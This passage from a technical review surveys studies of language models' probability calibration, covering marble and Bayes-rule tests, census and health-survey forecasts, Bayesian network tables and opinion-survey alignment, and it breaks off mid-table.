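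The order of the colours also mattered, and averaging over both orders does not always correct for it. When purple came before white, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all its probability on purple, whatever the numbers were. When white came first, it almost always favoured the more numerous colour. With 99 purple marbles and 98 white ones, purple gets close to 100% in both orders, so the average is also close to 100%, although the right answer is about 50%. With one more white marble than purple, purple gets about 100% in one order and 0% in the other, and the average is close to the right answer by luck.

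*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Kensho, where Lovering works, repeated the marble test on newer OpenAI models with 10,000 prompts each. None was well calibrated, and GPT-4o remained the closest. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured whichever colour came first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return token probabilities only when their reasoning is switched off, so the results do not show how either would answer after working out the odds.

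### Exact probabilities and typed decision models

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* introduces Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 92 problems written in 365 versions. In each problem, the model must judge whether a statement is true, given enough information to calculate its exact probability. The easiest problems give that probability directly, and the hardest require several updates by Bayes' rule. Porcedda put every version to Jev as a Noul, as a two-option Choice, and as a ten-level Score running from "Completely false" to "Completely true". He converted the average Score level to a probability. He also tested SemIf, an open model that answers only Choice questions.

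| Model and question type | Average distance from the right distribution | Average distance between equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, Noul | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Jev, Score | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, Choice | 0.371 | 0.117 |

Both columns give total variation distances, which for a true/false question equal the difference in the probability of "true". The second column compares versions with the same answer. For example, one version describes 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, and another describes 80,000 and 20,000. The probability of drawing a zor is 80% in both, but Jev's Choice probabilities differed by an average of 10 points between such versions.

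Porcedda suggests that Jev's Choice type leaves out a third possibility, "uncertain", and rescales the other two probabilities. If Jev's internal probabilities were 0.40 for true, 0.37 for uncertain and 0.23 for false, Choice would return 0.40/0.63, or about 0.63, for true. A formula based on this idea accounts for 83% of the variation in the Choice answers, but he fitted its parameters to those same answers, and he does not claim to have found how Jev works internally. A simpler explanation could be a bias toward the second option or the word "True", since his example question lists "False" first and "True" second. Reversing the options would help to distinguish these explanations.

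Duan and colleagues found much larger errors with four options. They wrote 200 questions about a hidden label that could be A, B, C or D. Half gave only the frequency of each label, and the rest added a clue and its probability under each label. Suppose the labels have frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the clue has probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 under them. Multiplying each label's frequency by its clue probability gives 0.04, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.04. After rescaling, B has a probability of 56% and the others about 15% each, so the clue moves B ahead of A.

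| Model and readout | Error for the likeliest label, frequencies only | Error for the likeliest label, with a clue | Picked the likeliest label, with a clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 53.8 points | 28.1 points | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written without reasoning | 2.9 points | 12.4 points | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written after reasoning | 0.1 points | 0.8 points | 100% |

On the questions without a clue, Jev picked the most likely label all 100 times but gave it an average probability of 89.4%, when the right figure was 35.6%. If an answer key listed the most likely label as correct, the same answers would look underconfident, with an ECE of about 0.11, because Jev would be right every time but only 89.4% sure on average. Such a key suits the question "Which label is most common?", which has a certain answer, but not "Which label does this object have?", where the answer is uncertain. A model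 trained mainly on questions with answer keys might treat the second question like the first.

Qwen's errors were small, but to write "36%" it only had to divide one number by another. Label scoring on the same questions might still have given results as extreme as GPT-4o's on the marbles.

### Conditional probabilities from supplied counts

A prompt can also contain a whole joint distribution and ask for a conditional probability. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues tested this with tables of counts in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025). One prompt describes 60 observations of three variables, X, Y and Z. Of the 30 observations with X = A, 15 have Z = E, 9 have Z = F and 6 have Z = G, so the conditional probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table also splits the counts by Y, so a model has to find the right rows and add up pairs of counts before dividing by 30.

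All six models wrote their estimates as numbers. They were close to perfect when they only had to turn each count into a share of the total, but most were worse at conditional probabilities. With 54 combinations in the table, the average total variation distance for conditional probabilities was 0.198 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.084 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.016 for GPT-4.1-mini. Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced the errors substantially.

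The strongest models had more trouble with counting than with conditioning. Pournemat and colleagues replaced the table with a list of the raw observations and asked Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini for the most common combination. Both models had been nearly perfect with the table, but with the list their accuracy fell steadily as the number of possible combinations grew. GPT-4.1-mini almost recovered its earlier accuracy when it could write and run code to count. Researchers who want a model to use past survey data should therefore put tabulated results in the prompt rather than individual records.

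In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a long list of samples from the joint distribution in one reply, and their frequencies matched the target more closely than those of samples from an ordinary random number generator. A model writes each sample in such a list with the earlier ones in its context, and the samples were not independent. When asked for one sample per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini strongly favoured common outcomes and rarely produced rare ones. A good match within one reply is therefore not evidence that separately generated respondents will have the right frequencies.

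### Stated answers and completion probabilities

A model can calculate a probability correctly and still assign next-token probabilities that disagree with it. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues tested this in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, using about 1,300 scenarios and ten open models chosen to reflect the state of the art in late 2025. They gave the models each scenario both as a multiple-choice question about the probability of an outcome and as a text that stopped just before the outcome, for the model to complete.

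One scenario concerns Sam, a hospital worker. The prompt gives the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among staff on surgical wards and among other staff, and says that 18% of staff work on surgical wards. The overall rates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{burnout:}\quad & 0.18 \times 8\% + 0.82 \times 16\% = 14.6\% \\
\text{anxiety:}\quad & 0.18 \times 13\% + 0.82 \times 10\% = 10.5\%
\end{aligned}$$

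and depression is rarer than either. When asked for Sam's probability of anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B put 99.96% on the correct option, 11%. But when a reply began by concluding that Sam was most likely to suffer from, it put 99.08% on "anxiety", although burnout is more common. It then calculated the correct rate for each condition and still named anxiety as the most likely.

The model chose the wrong condition in this example, but its near-certainty was not itself a mistake. Because "most likely" limits the answer to a single diagnosis, 99% on "burnout" would have been a good answer. The coin and dice scenarios test the probabilities better because their completions end with the result of a flip or roll.

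For a single roll of a fair die, Llama 3.3 70B's completion probabilities were close to one in six for each face. When the prompt mentioned an earlier roll of the same die, the probabilities shifted towards or away from the earlier result, though the two rolls are independent. The other models had similar problems. A change in a model's probabilities after a survey answer therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned something about the respondent.

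The models also showed strong preferences in simple choices between equally likely options. When told that two options, A and B, were equally likely, the models gave A a probability between 0.72 and 0.99. With six options, they gave A between 0.24 and 0.79 instead of the correct 0.17. Most of these problems were easy for the models when posed as multiple-choice questions.

Verbalized probabilities therefore have an advantage when the prompt contains the numbers needed to calculate the answer, because the model can write "50%" instead of having to assign two tokens equal probability. This advantage may disappear when the prompt contains nothing to calculate from, as in most survey forecasts.

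### Why population frequencies need separate tests

An answer key can omit frequencies even when the question is about a population. JEVal includes 200 questions that ask for the most common answer to a survey item in a particular country. A model can be calibrated on these questions whether 51% or 95% of people gave the most common answer.

The marble and dice prompts test frequencies directly, but they also give the model those frequencies. A model that passes can use numbers in its prompt, but to forecast a survey result, such as how many Americans have a retirement account, it has to know or infer the frequencies itself.

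This difference can help a researcher find the cause of a bad forecast. On the retirement question, Jev gave "yes" a probability of 69.7%, while the panel's "yes" share was 56.4%. The researcher could add the true share to the prompt and ask again about a randomly chosen panel member. If Jev then returned close to 56%, the original error probably came from lacking that information. If it returned 90%, Jev would be distorting a frequency stated in the prompt, and better information about the population would not fix the forecast.

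A model's errors in estimating population shares may not predict its errors on probability questions. Jev overstated the share of people with retirement accounts by 13 percentage points, but it overstated the probability of the most likely label in JEVal's simplest probability questions by 54 points, even though those questions gave the frequencies.

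## Tests against census and health records

Census and health surveys record outcomes that vary between people, and the odds of these outcomes do not appear in the prompt. To test a model on such records, a researcher describes a real person by some of the recorded facts and asks the model for another. The researcher repeats this for many people and compares the model's probabilities with the recorded outcomes.

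### Income forecasts with two readouts

In 2024 Cruz and colleagues released folktexts, a software package that turns American Community Survey records for about 3.2 million people into prompts. The prompts cover five outcomes: an income above $50,000, employment, a change of address in the past year, a commute longer than 20 minutes, and public health insurance. They tested 17 models: GPT-4o mini and the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models.

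Their main test covered the incomes of 160,000 employed people, each described by ten facts such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours. The language models got no solved examples. For comparison, the researchers trained two conventional statistical models, logistic regression and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees), on the records of 1.5 million other people.

They obtained probabilities from each language model in two ways. The first was label scoring, averaged over both orders of the answers. For the second, a verbalized probability, they asked the model for a number, began its reply with "0.", and took the most probable numeric token at each of the next two steps.

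| Model | ECE, label scoring | ECE, verbalized | Brier, label scoring | Brier, verbalized | AUC, label scoring | AUC, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
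| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.18 | – | 0.79 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.13 | – | 0.90 | – |

About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so a forecast of 37% for everyone would have had a Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63, or 0.233. With label scoring, only eight of the 17 models clearly beat that score. GPT-4o mini did not, although it ranked people well. It picked the right answer for 74% of them, and its ECE was 0.24, close to the 0.26 that a model with the same accuracy would have had if it were always completely certain. When GPT-4o mini wrote out a probability instead, its ECE fell to 0.05 and its Brier score to 0.16.

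Verbalized probabilities lowered the ECE of instruction-tuned models in 38 of the 45 combinations of model and outcome. They usually ranked people slightly less accurately, perhaps because the models wrote only a few different numbers, which left many people tied. The effect on ECE was mixed for base models.

GPT-4o mini did well on income but not on every other outcome. The next table gives the ECE of three instruction-tuned models, with the value for label scoring before the slash and the value for verbalized probabilities after it.

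| Outcome | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Employed | 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.38 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Changed address | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 0.39 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.12 |
| Public health insurance | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.13 |

Some of the low calibration errors come from predictions that barely distinguish one outcome from the other. For changes of address, Mixtral's verbalized probabilities had an ECE of 0.05 but an AUC of only 0.54, and their Brier score of 0.20 was no better than that of always predicting the overall rate. XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.74 on the same question, so the facts in the prompt contained useful information. Cruz and colleagues conclude that checking a model on a new outcome will probably always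 require some labelled data, which removes part of the appeal of using a language model without training data.

### The effect of instruction tuning

With label scoring, instruction tuning raised the ECE on income for six of the eight open models. Base models were underconfident and put nearly everyone close to 0.5, while tuned models were overconfident and often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B's average confidence, meaning its probability for the more likely answer, was 7 points below its accuracy before tuning and 22 points above it afterwards. Its AUC was 0.86 both times, so tuning spread the probabilities out without improving how well they ranked people.

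The tuned models behaved as the theory of reward training predicts. The theory gave no particular reason to expect underconfidence in base models, and the method of reading out probabilities may partly explain it. If a base model mostly favours the letter A, whichever answer A stands for, averaging over the two answer orders pulls the model's probability for each answer towards 0.5.

Cruz and colleagues also varied how much information the prompt included about each person. They began with place of birth and race, which are weak predictors of income, and added two facts at a time until they reached ten. The base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B both gave less extreme probabilities when they had fewer facts, as they should. But the standard deviation of the base model's probabilities stayed between 0.02 and 0.06, while the tuned model's ranged from 0.16 to 0.41. So the tuned model gave widely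 different probabilities even when the prompt contained almost no information to justify them.

In the wider set of Llama and Mistral models, each addition to the description improved the ranking but not calibration. As the description grew, ECE tended to rise for the Mistral models and stayed about level for the Llama models.

### Racial groups

Calibration also differed between racial groups. Two instruction-tuned models, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, assigned Black people lower probabilities of a high income than Asian people with the same observed rate of high incomes. The average gap was 0.17 for Mixtral and 0.13 for Yi. These were the worst cases, and most other models had much smaller gaps. For GPT-4o mini, verbalized probabilities reduced both the differences between groups and the overall error.

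Cruz and colleagues compared each group's average probability with its actual rate. Relative to White and Asian people, base models overestimated the incomes of Black people and tuned models underestimated them. The only exceptions were the two tuned Gemma models, which predicted a high income for everyone.

Much of the pattern could arise even if the model did not use race. A forecast of 50% for everyone is 20 points too high for a group in which 30% have high incomes, and correct for a group in which 50% do. Pushing probabilities away from 50% has the opposite effect. Race was also the least important of the ten facts, judging by how much the AUC fell when the researchers shuffled each one between people.

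This explanation does not account for the gaps for Mixtral and Yi. If a model exaggerated everyone's true probability by the same rule, two people with the same true probability would receive the same score, whatever their race. So those models must have treated the groups differently, based on either race itself or facts associated with it.

### Good ranking with the wrong scale

Most of the larger language models ranked people by income better than the logistic regression did, without being trained on the data. One reason is that they received each occupation by name, while the conventional models received a numeric code with more than 500 possible values. Shuffling the occupations lowered the performance of the Llama 3 models considerably more than that of XGBoost, which relied more on age and working hours. Ordinary text contains plenty of evidence that surgeons earn more than cashiers,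 but a model is less likely to learn from it what share of people with ten given characteristics earn more than $50,000.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this problem beyond census data. The study used the folktexts software on 31 datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and transport, with up to 1,000 people or cases from each. Across the datasets' main questions, label scoring gave GPT-4o mini a median AUC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24. For Llama 3.1 8B, the medians were 0.71 and 0.17.

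For many datasets, a model's probabilities were either too high or too low across almost the whole range. This error differs from overconfidence, which makes low probabilities too low and high ones too high. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models often identify which facts matter but fail to match the overall rate of the outcome.

Such an error can leave the AUC unchanged. The base version of Llama 3 8B may have made this error on the income question. Its AUC was 0.81, but the answer it gave the higher probability was correct for only 38% of people, about the same accuracy as choosing "above $50,000" for everyone.

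Ren and colleagues also tested whether a model's success on one question predicts its success on another. They took about ten further facts from each dataset and had the models forecast each from the rest, which made 285 additional tasks. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC. The other 81% was between questions within the same dataset, partly because some facts are harder to predict than others. When the researchers divided each AUC by that of an XGBoost model trained on the same task, the share between datasets rose to 53%. Even so, a good forecast on one survey question is only weak evidence that the model will forecast another question in the same survey well.

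The probabilities can still be useful for deciding which forecasts to trust. On tasks where a model ranked people well, forecasts near 0 or 1 were right more often than forecasts near 0.5, even when the probabilities were badly calibrated. Before any outcomes were known, the distribution of a model's forecasts also gave some indication of how well it would do on a task. Asking the model how well it would do was less reliable.

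### Benchmarks of conditional distributions

If a language model's main difficulty is estimating the overall rate, a baseline that assigns everyone that rate should be hard for it to beat. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in a benchmark built from ten US data sources. Among them are the census, arrest statistics, and the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a large telephone health survey run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Of the 169 tasks, 75 condition on one fact (for example, the chance that someone of a given age has ever used marijuana), and the other 94 condition on two to five (for example, the chance of diabetes given age, sex and income).

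The researchers compared label scoring, averaged over orderings of the options, with a second method in which they asked the model for the probability directly. They gave it 22 possible answers: 0%, 100%, and twenty bands of five percentage points each. They took the model's most probable answer as its forecast, using the midpoint if that answer was a band.

The score for a task compares the model's average distance $D$ from the true distribution with that of a forecaster who knows nothing:

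$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\; 0\right)$$

For tasks that condition on one fact, the baseline gives every option the same probability. For other tasks, the baseline either gives everyone a 50% probability or predicts the more common outcome with certainty, whichever is more accurate. Suppose 20% of every group has an illness. Giving everyone a 0% probability of having it is off by 20 points, so a model that is off by 12 points on average scores 40.

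With label scoring, the best open models averaged 22 on tasks with one condition and 17 on tasks with several. Asking for the probability raised these averages to 41 and 33. This agrees with the folktexts results, though choosing from 22 bands differs slightly from writing a number.

Plečko and colleagues compared open and closed models on 63 tasks. A forecast that gave everyone the true overall rate scored 46 on those tasks. By their account, every model they tested would score close to zero if that forecast replaced the original baseline. A researcher who can look up the overall rate may therefore get closer to the true probabilities by using it for everyone than by using the model. But a constant forecast can't rank people, so the model may still add information once its probabilities are correctly scaled.

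Instruction tuning looks better in this benchmark than in folktexts. On the tasks with several conditions, the tuned version of each model did at least as well as its base version on average. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the metrics treat overconfidence differently. This benchmark is designed to give about zero to a base model that puts everyone near 0.5, and an overconfident tuned model cannot score below zero. ECE can rate an overconfident model worse than a forecast of 0.5 for everyone, which would have had an ECE of only 0.13 on the income question.

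Plečko and colleagues then tried to teach two small models the correct frequencies. For each of two surveys, they had a language model write 2,500 short stories about people drawn from the data, such as a 22-year-old who works in a bookshop and doesn't smoke. They trained the small models to predict the text of these stories. The models improved on some tasks and got worse on others. In principle, a model minimises log loss on such text by learning the right frequencies. But 2,500 people include only a few examples of most combinations of facts, and a model that learns to continue a story may not apply what it learned when choosing between the labels A and B.

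Web access did not help either. The researchers retested GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, eight of them about marijuana use, and let it search the web for each query. It still scored zero on all 11. The web may have the overall rate but not the rates for each combination of age, race and education, or the model may have failed to find or use those rates.

### Later models

The 2025 studies give little evidence that newer models avoid the pattern found in 2024. In Ren and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had a median AUC of 0.82, higher than the smaller models, but ranking cases better does not by itself make the probabilities calibrated. In Plečko and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, scored higher than the open models but still did poorly against the constant forecast.

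All of these are much older than the GPT-6 models and Jev. Qwen3.8-27B's label probabilities were fairly well calibrated on classification datasets despite instruction tuning, so the severe overconfidence seen in 2024 is not inevitable. However, most of those datasets have answer keys, so they don't test how well a model estimates population frequencies.

### Filling in the tables of Bayesian networks

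Another test elicits whole tables of conditional probabilities from a model, for use in a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. If an arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer, the table gives the probability of lung cancer for smokers and for non-smokers. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the joint distribution of the variables.

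*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on 80 published Bayesian networks from fields including medicine, engineering and business. The models were given each network's structure without its probabilities and asked to fill them in. They wrote out their probabilities, either one state at a time or as a complete distribution. For seven of the eight models, asking about each state separately and then rescaling the answers so they summed to 1 worked better.

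With both methods, the models that do not reason at length gave probabilities closer to the published tables than equal probabilities were. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. When the researchers replaced the variables in the questions with unrelated ones, the answers were barely better than random numbers, so the models were using the content of the questions.

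Token probabilities for the names of the states did worse than random numbers. The error measure probably contributed to this. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, usually defined as

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the estimate. It penalizes heavily any estimate that gives a small probability to something fairly common. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, an estimate of 0.99 and 0.01 has a divergence of 0.78, compared with 0.08 for equal probabilities. The total variation distances are much closer, at 0.29 and 0.20. An overconfident readout can thus look far worse than guessing even when it usually favours the right state.

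Nafar and colleagues also combined the models' estimates with data. They treat an estimate $q_i$ as if it came from $\alpha$ earlier observations and add the real counts $c_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{\alpha q_i + c_i}{\alpha + \sum_j c_j}$$

With $\alpha = 10$, an estimate of 0.30 and three cases among five people give (3 + 3)/15, or 0.40. With GPT-4o's estimates and only three observations drawn from each network, this method beat tables calculated from 30 observations alone. With 10,000 observations, tables calculated from the data alone did better than this method. Rough conditional probabilities from a model can therefore help when data are scarce, but they should not be used uncorrected.

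The published tables are an imperfect standard because people who build such networks sometimes use expert judgement where data are lacking. For those entries, the test measures agreement with experts rather than with observed frequencies.

Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024), in *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, compared models' answers with real data from Airbnb listings, a US survey of time use and the World Values Survey. They had a language model propose up to four relevant variables and estimate their separate distributions and some conditional ones. Since such estimates usually contradict one another, they looked for the joint distribution $p$ that minimizes

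$$-H(p) + w\sum_i \bigl(b_i - P_p(A_i \mid B_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here $b_i$ is the model's estimate of the probability of $A_i$ given $B_i$, and $P_p$ is the value implied by $p$. The entropy term $H(p)$ makes the distribution more even where the estimates don't determine it, and $w$ sets how closely $p$ must follow the estimates. Reconciling the estimates made them consistent, but the resulting answers were about as far from the data, in total variation distance, as those the model gave when asked directly.

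### Stated probabilities and decisions

Verbalized probabilities have done better in most of these tests, but a model might write a sensible number that has little to do with how it would act. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, examined this with medical questions, including one set based on the BRFSS. They linked 22 variables from the survey, such as blood pressure, income, exercise and diabetes, in a Bayesian network. They filled in its tables with observed frequencies, leaving out combinations with fewer than 100 respondents. The network let them calculate the probability of diabetes or prediabetes for, say, an obese man in late middle age with a history of high blood pressure.

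The study used these distributions mainly to examine how probabilities relate to decisions, not to measure calibration. For each of 200 descriptions, the researchers asked a model for the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether it could make a diagnosis and which one it would choose if it had to. They repeated everything five times with GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Three other sets of questions covered heart disease, fever and crying in infants.

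If the stated probability $p$ contains everything the model has inferred about the patient, its decision $a$ should add nothing to a forecast of the true condition $Y$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid p, a) = P(Y=1 \mid p)$$

Suppose a model's stated probability of illness is 30% for each of many patients. If 45% of those it would diagnose turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the rest, then its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

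Every model failed this test on every set of questions, but by widely varying amounts. On the BRFSS questions, adding the decision reduced a forecast's squared error by about 30% for Llama and by less than 1% for the others. For heart disease, the reductions ranged from 10% to 22%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities, which cannot separate patients who received the same probability, did not remove the dependence.

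Decisions usually moved in step with the stated probabilities, though the evidence was weakest for diabetes, where no model showed a clear increase across the whole range. Telling Llama that it would be scored by squared error typically changed its diabetes probabilities by 25 points, compared with about 4 points when the prompt stayed the same. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the change was no larger than the variation under an unchanged prompt.

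Label scoring measures how strongly the model favours each answer, so it is closer to the decision in this experiment than to the stated number. This may be another reason label scoring ranked people slightly better in folktexts, while verbalized probabilities were better calibrated. A researcher with both measures could combine them.

### Small groups and published data

Sampling error limits how finely any of these tests can check conditional probabilities. In a group of 100 people with a true rate of 20%, the observed share has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so even a forecast of exactly 20% would miss it by about 3 points on average. Ten yes/no facts divide a population into 1,024 groups, so a survey of 100,000 people would have an average of 98 in each, and far fewer in the rare ones.

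Sampling error can't explain the main results. With 160,000 people in ten bins, folktexts averages 16,000 people per bin, and the standard error for a bin of that size is at most 0.4 points. Ren and colleagues' samples of 1,000 are noisier, but with ten bins of 100 people, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have an ECE of only a few points. The median ECEs for their two main models were 17 and 24 points.

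Sampling error matters more for detailed comparisons. Yamin and colleagues require at least 100 respondents per combination, which keeps the observed frequencies reliable but removes the rare combinations, where there is the least theoretical reason to expect a model to be right. Plečko and colleagues instead fit a model of many small decision trees to the survey, so that each group's estimate also draws on data from similar groups. The reference values they use to judge language models therefore include the fitted model's errors. They also resample the data to estimate how far it could differ from the population by chance, and treat a language model within that margin as perfect.

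Exposure during training is harder to rule out. The census records, the BRFSS data and the collection of Bayesian networks are all public. In Plečko and colleagues' benchmark, models did best on arrests, college degrees, occupations and census questions, and government websites publish the tables behind the questions for the first three. The researchers tested for memorization by checking whether models scored higher on tasks where their answers were more certain, and found no such relation. But that check was designed to detect memorized questions and answers, and a model could learn a published rate from many differently worded pages.

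Whether such exposure is a problem depends on the purpose. It is not a problem for someone who only wants the US diabetes rate for 2023, even if the model learned it from a government table. But accurate recall of old tables is not evidence that the model can forecast for a population that nobody has surveyed. Evidence for that has to come from outcomes the model could not have read about.

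## Tests against the answer shares of surveyed groups

Opinion surveys let researchers compare a model's probabilities with the answer shares of a group, rather than with one outcome per person. The prompt may name only a population, specify a demographic group within it, or describe one person in detail.

### The OpinionQA method

Most of these studies build on a method that Santurkar and colleagues introduced with the OpinionQA dataset. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls, along with the answer shares of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups. Santurkar and colleagues use label scoring, keep the options in the survey's order, and treat refusals separately. In one example, the prompt describes a Democrat and asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The model gives the four options log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8,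 −13.4 and −14.8, which convert to 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and almost nothing for the other two.

Total variation distance ignores the order of such options. If everyone answers "a great deal", it treats a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" as no better than one that puts it all on "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore use a Wasserstein distance $W$, which multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps it moves along the scale. For a question with $N$ options, the alignment score is

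$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

With four options, the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0. The researchers average these scores over all the questions.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without naming a group in the prompt. All 60 surveyed groups were closer to the overall US public than any model was. On most topics, the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to worsen the match, and one model trained this way, text-davinci-003, assigned approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99%. Describing a group in the prompt usually brought a model modestly closer to that group.

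Santurkar and colleagues also found that training on human feedback moved the models' answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and that all the models represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly. Later work casts doubt on this kind of comparison between models and groups.

### Why a model can seem to represent a group

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the same method to 43 models and 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey. Americans' answers split much more evenly on some of these questions than on others. They divide almost equally by sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. But a given model spread its probability about as evenly on one question as on another, and larger models spread it more evenly on all of them.

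The cause was largely a preference for certain labels. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the probability of the label A over different orders of the answers and subtracting $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. A model that always picks A on a two-option question has a bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial bias towards or away from A on many questions. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and it was about as strong after instruction tuning. Models still favoured A when it was not the first label in the list, so the bias differs from the human tendency to choose the first option.

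Once the researchers averaged over the orders of the answer options, most distributions were close to uniform. On average, the models' answers were no closer to those of the US population, or of any state's population, than to a uniform distribution. Instruction tuning brought the answers closer to the census only in models with more than about 70 billion parameters.

A model with nearly uniform answers will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose one group splits 55/45 and another splits 80/20. A model that always answers 50/50 has a total variation distance of 0.05 from the first group and 0.30 from the second, even if it contains no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in other surveys that earlier studies had used. A researcher who claims that a model represents a group therefore needs to show at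 least that the model's answers are closer to the group's than a uniform distribution is.

A strong label bias can make the averages nearly uniform even when a model's probabilities depend on what the answers say. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.98 when it stands for "yes" and 0.90 when it stands for "no". The average probability of "yes" is (0.98 + 0.10)/2, or 0.54. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead removes a constant bias toward A and gives a probability of 0.70. Averaging over questions can also hide extreme probabilities on a few of them, such as the probability near 1 that text-davinci-003 gave to approving of Biden.

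Nearly uniform answers also make generated questionnaires easy to tell from real census records. If 95% of people answer "no" to a question and the model answers at random, a classifier can be right 72.5% of the time using that question alone. With a 25-question questionnaire, the classifier can use many such differences.

### Three readouts for the same groups

The choice of readout accounts for part of the poor match. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three readouts on 100 OpinionQA questions, 100 questions from international surveys, and a new survey in which 346 people read book summaries and rated how likely they were to read each book. The models had to predict the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country.

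The first readout was label scoring, with and without a temperature adjustment. For the second, the model wrote a sequence of 30 answers in one reply, such as "ABBBA...". For the third, it wrote out the percentages. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answer shares.

| Model | Written percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Label scoring | Label scoring, adjusted |
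|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Equal probabilities would have scored 0.363, better than unadjusted label scoring did for any of the three models that allowed it. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error, so its label probabilities evidently contained useful information about the groups but were far too concentrated. Llama's label probabilities remained worse than equal probabilities even after the adjustment.

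This concentration is compatible with the near-uniform averages that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. A model that gives 95% to whichever of two answers is labelled A is overconfident in every prompt, but its probabilities for the two answers average 50/50 over both orders.

Written percentages are also more accurate than the sequences, though part of that gap is sampling noise. Thirty answers drawn from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. If this noise is independent of the model's own error and the two combine like standard deviations, it would raise GPT-4's error from 0.229 to about 0.256, roughly half of the way to the observed 0.278. For Claude Opus, it would explain less than a third of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that a model can describe a distribution more accurately than it can generate answers that follow it.

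Even the best result, 0.226, means that about 23% of the answers would have to move to another option to match the group's real answer shares. These averages include prompts that showed the model the group's real shares on the five most similar questions, so a researcher without such data should expect larger errors.

### Forecasts for a whole population

Wu and Xiao asked Jev six questions with only the population in the prompt. Its error was 13 percentage points on retirement accounts and 2 percentage points on workplace abilities. The table shows the other four.

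| Question | Share choosing the first answer | Jev's probability |
|---|---|---|
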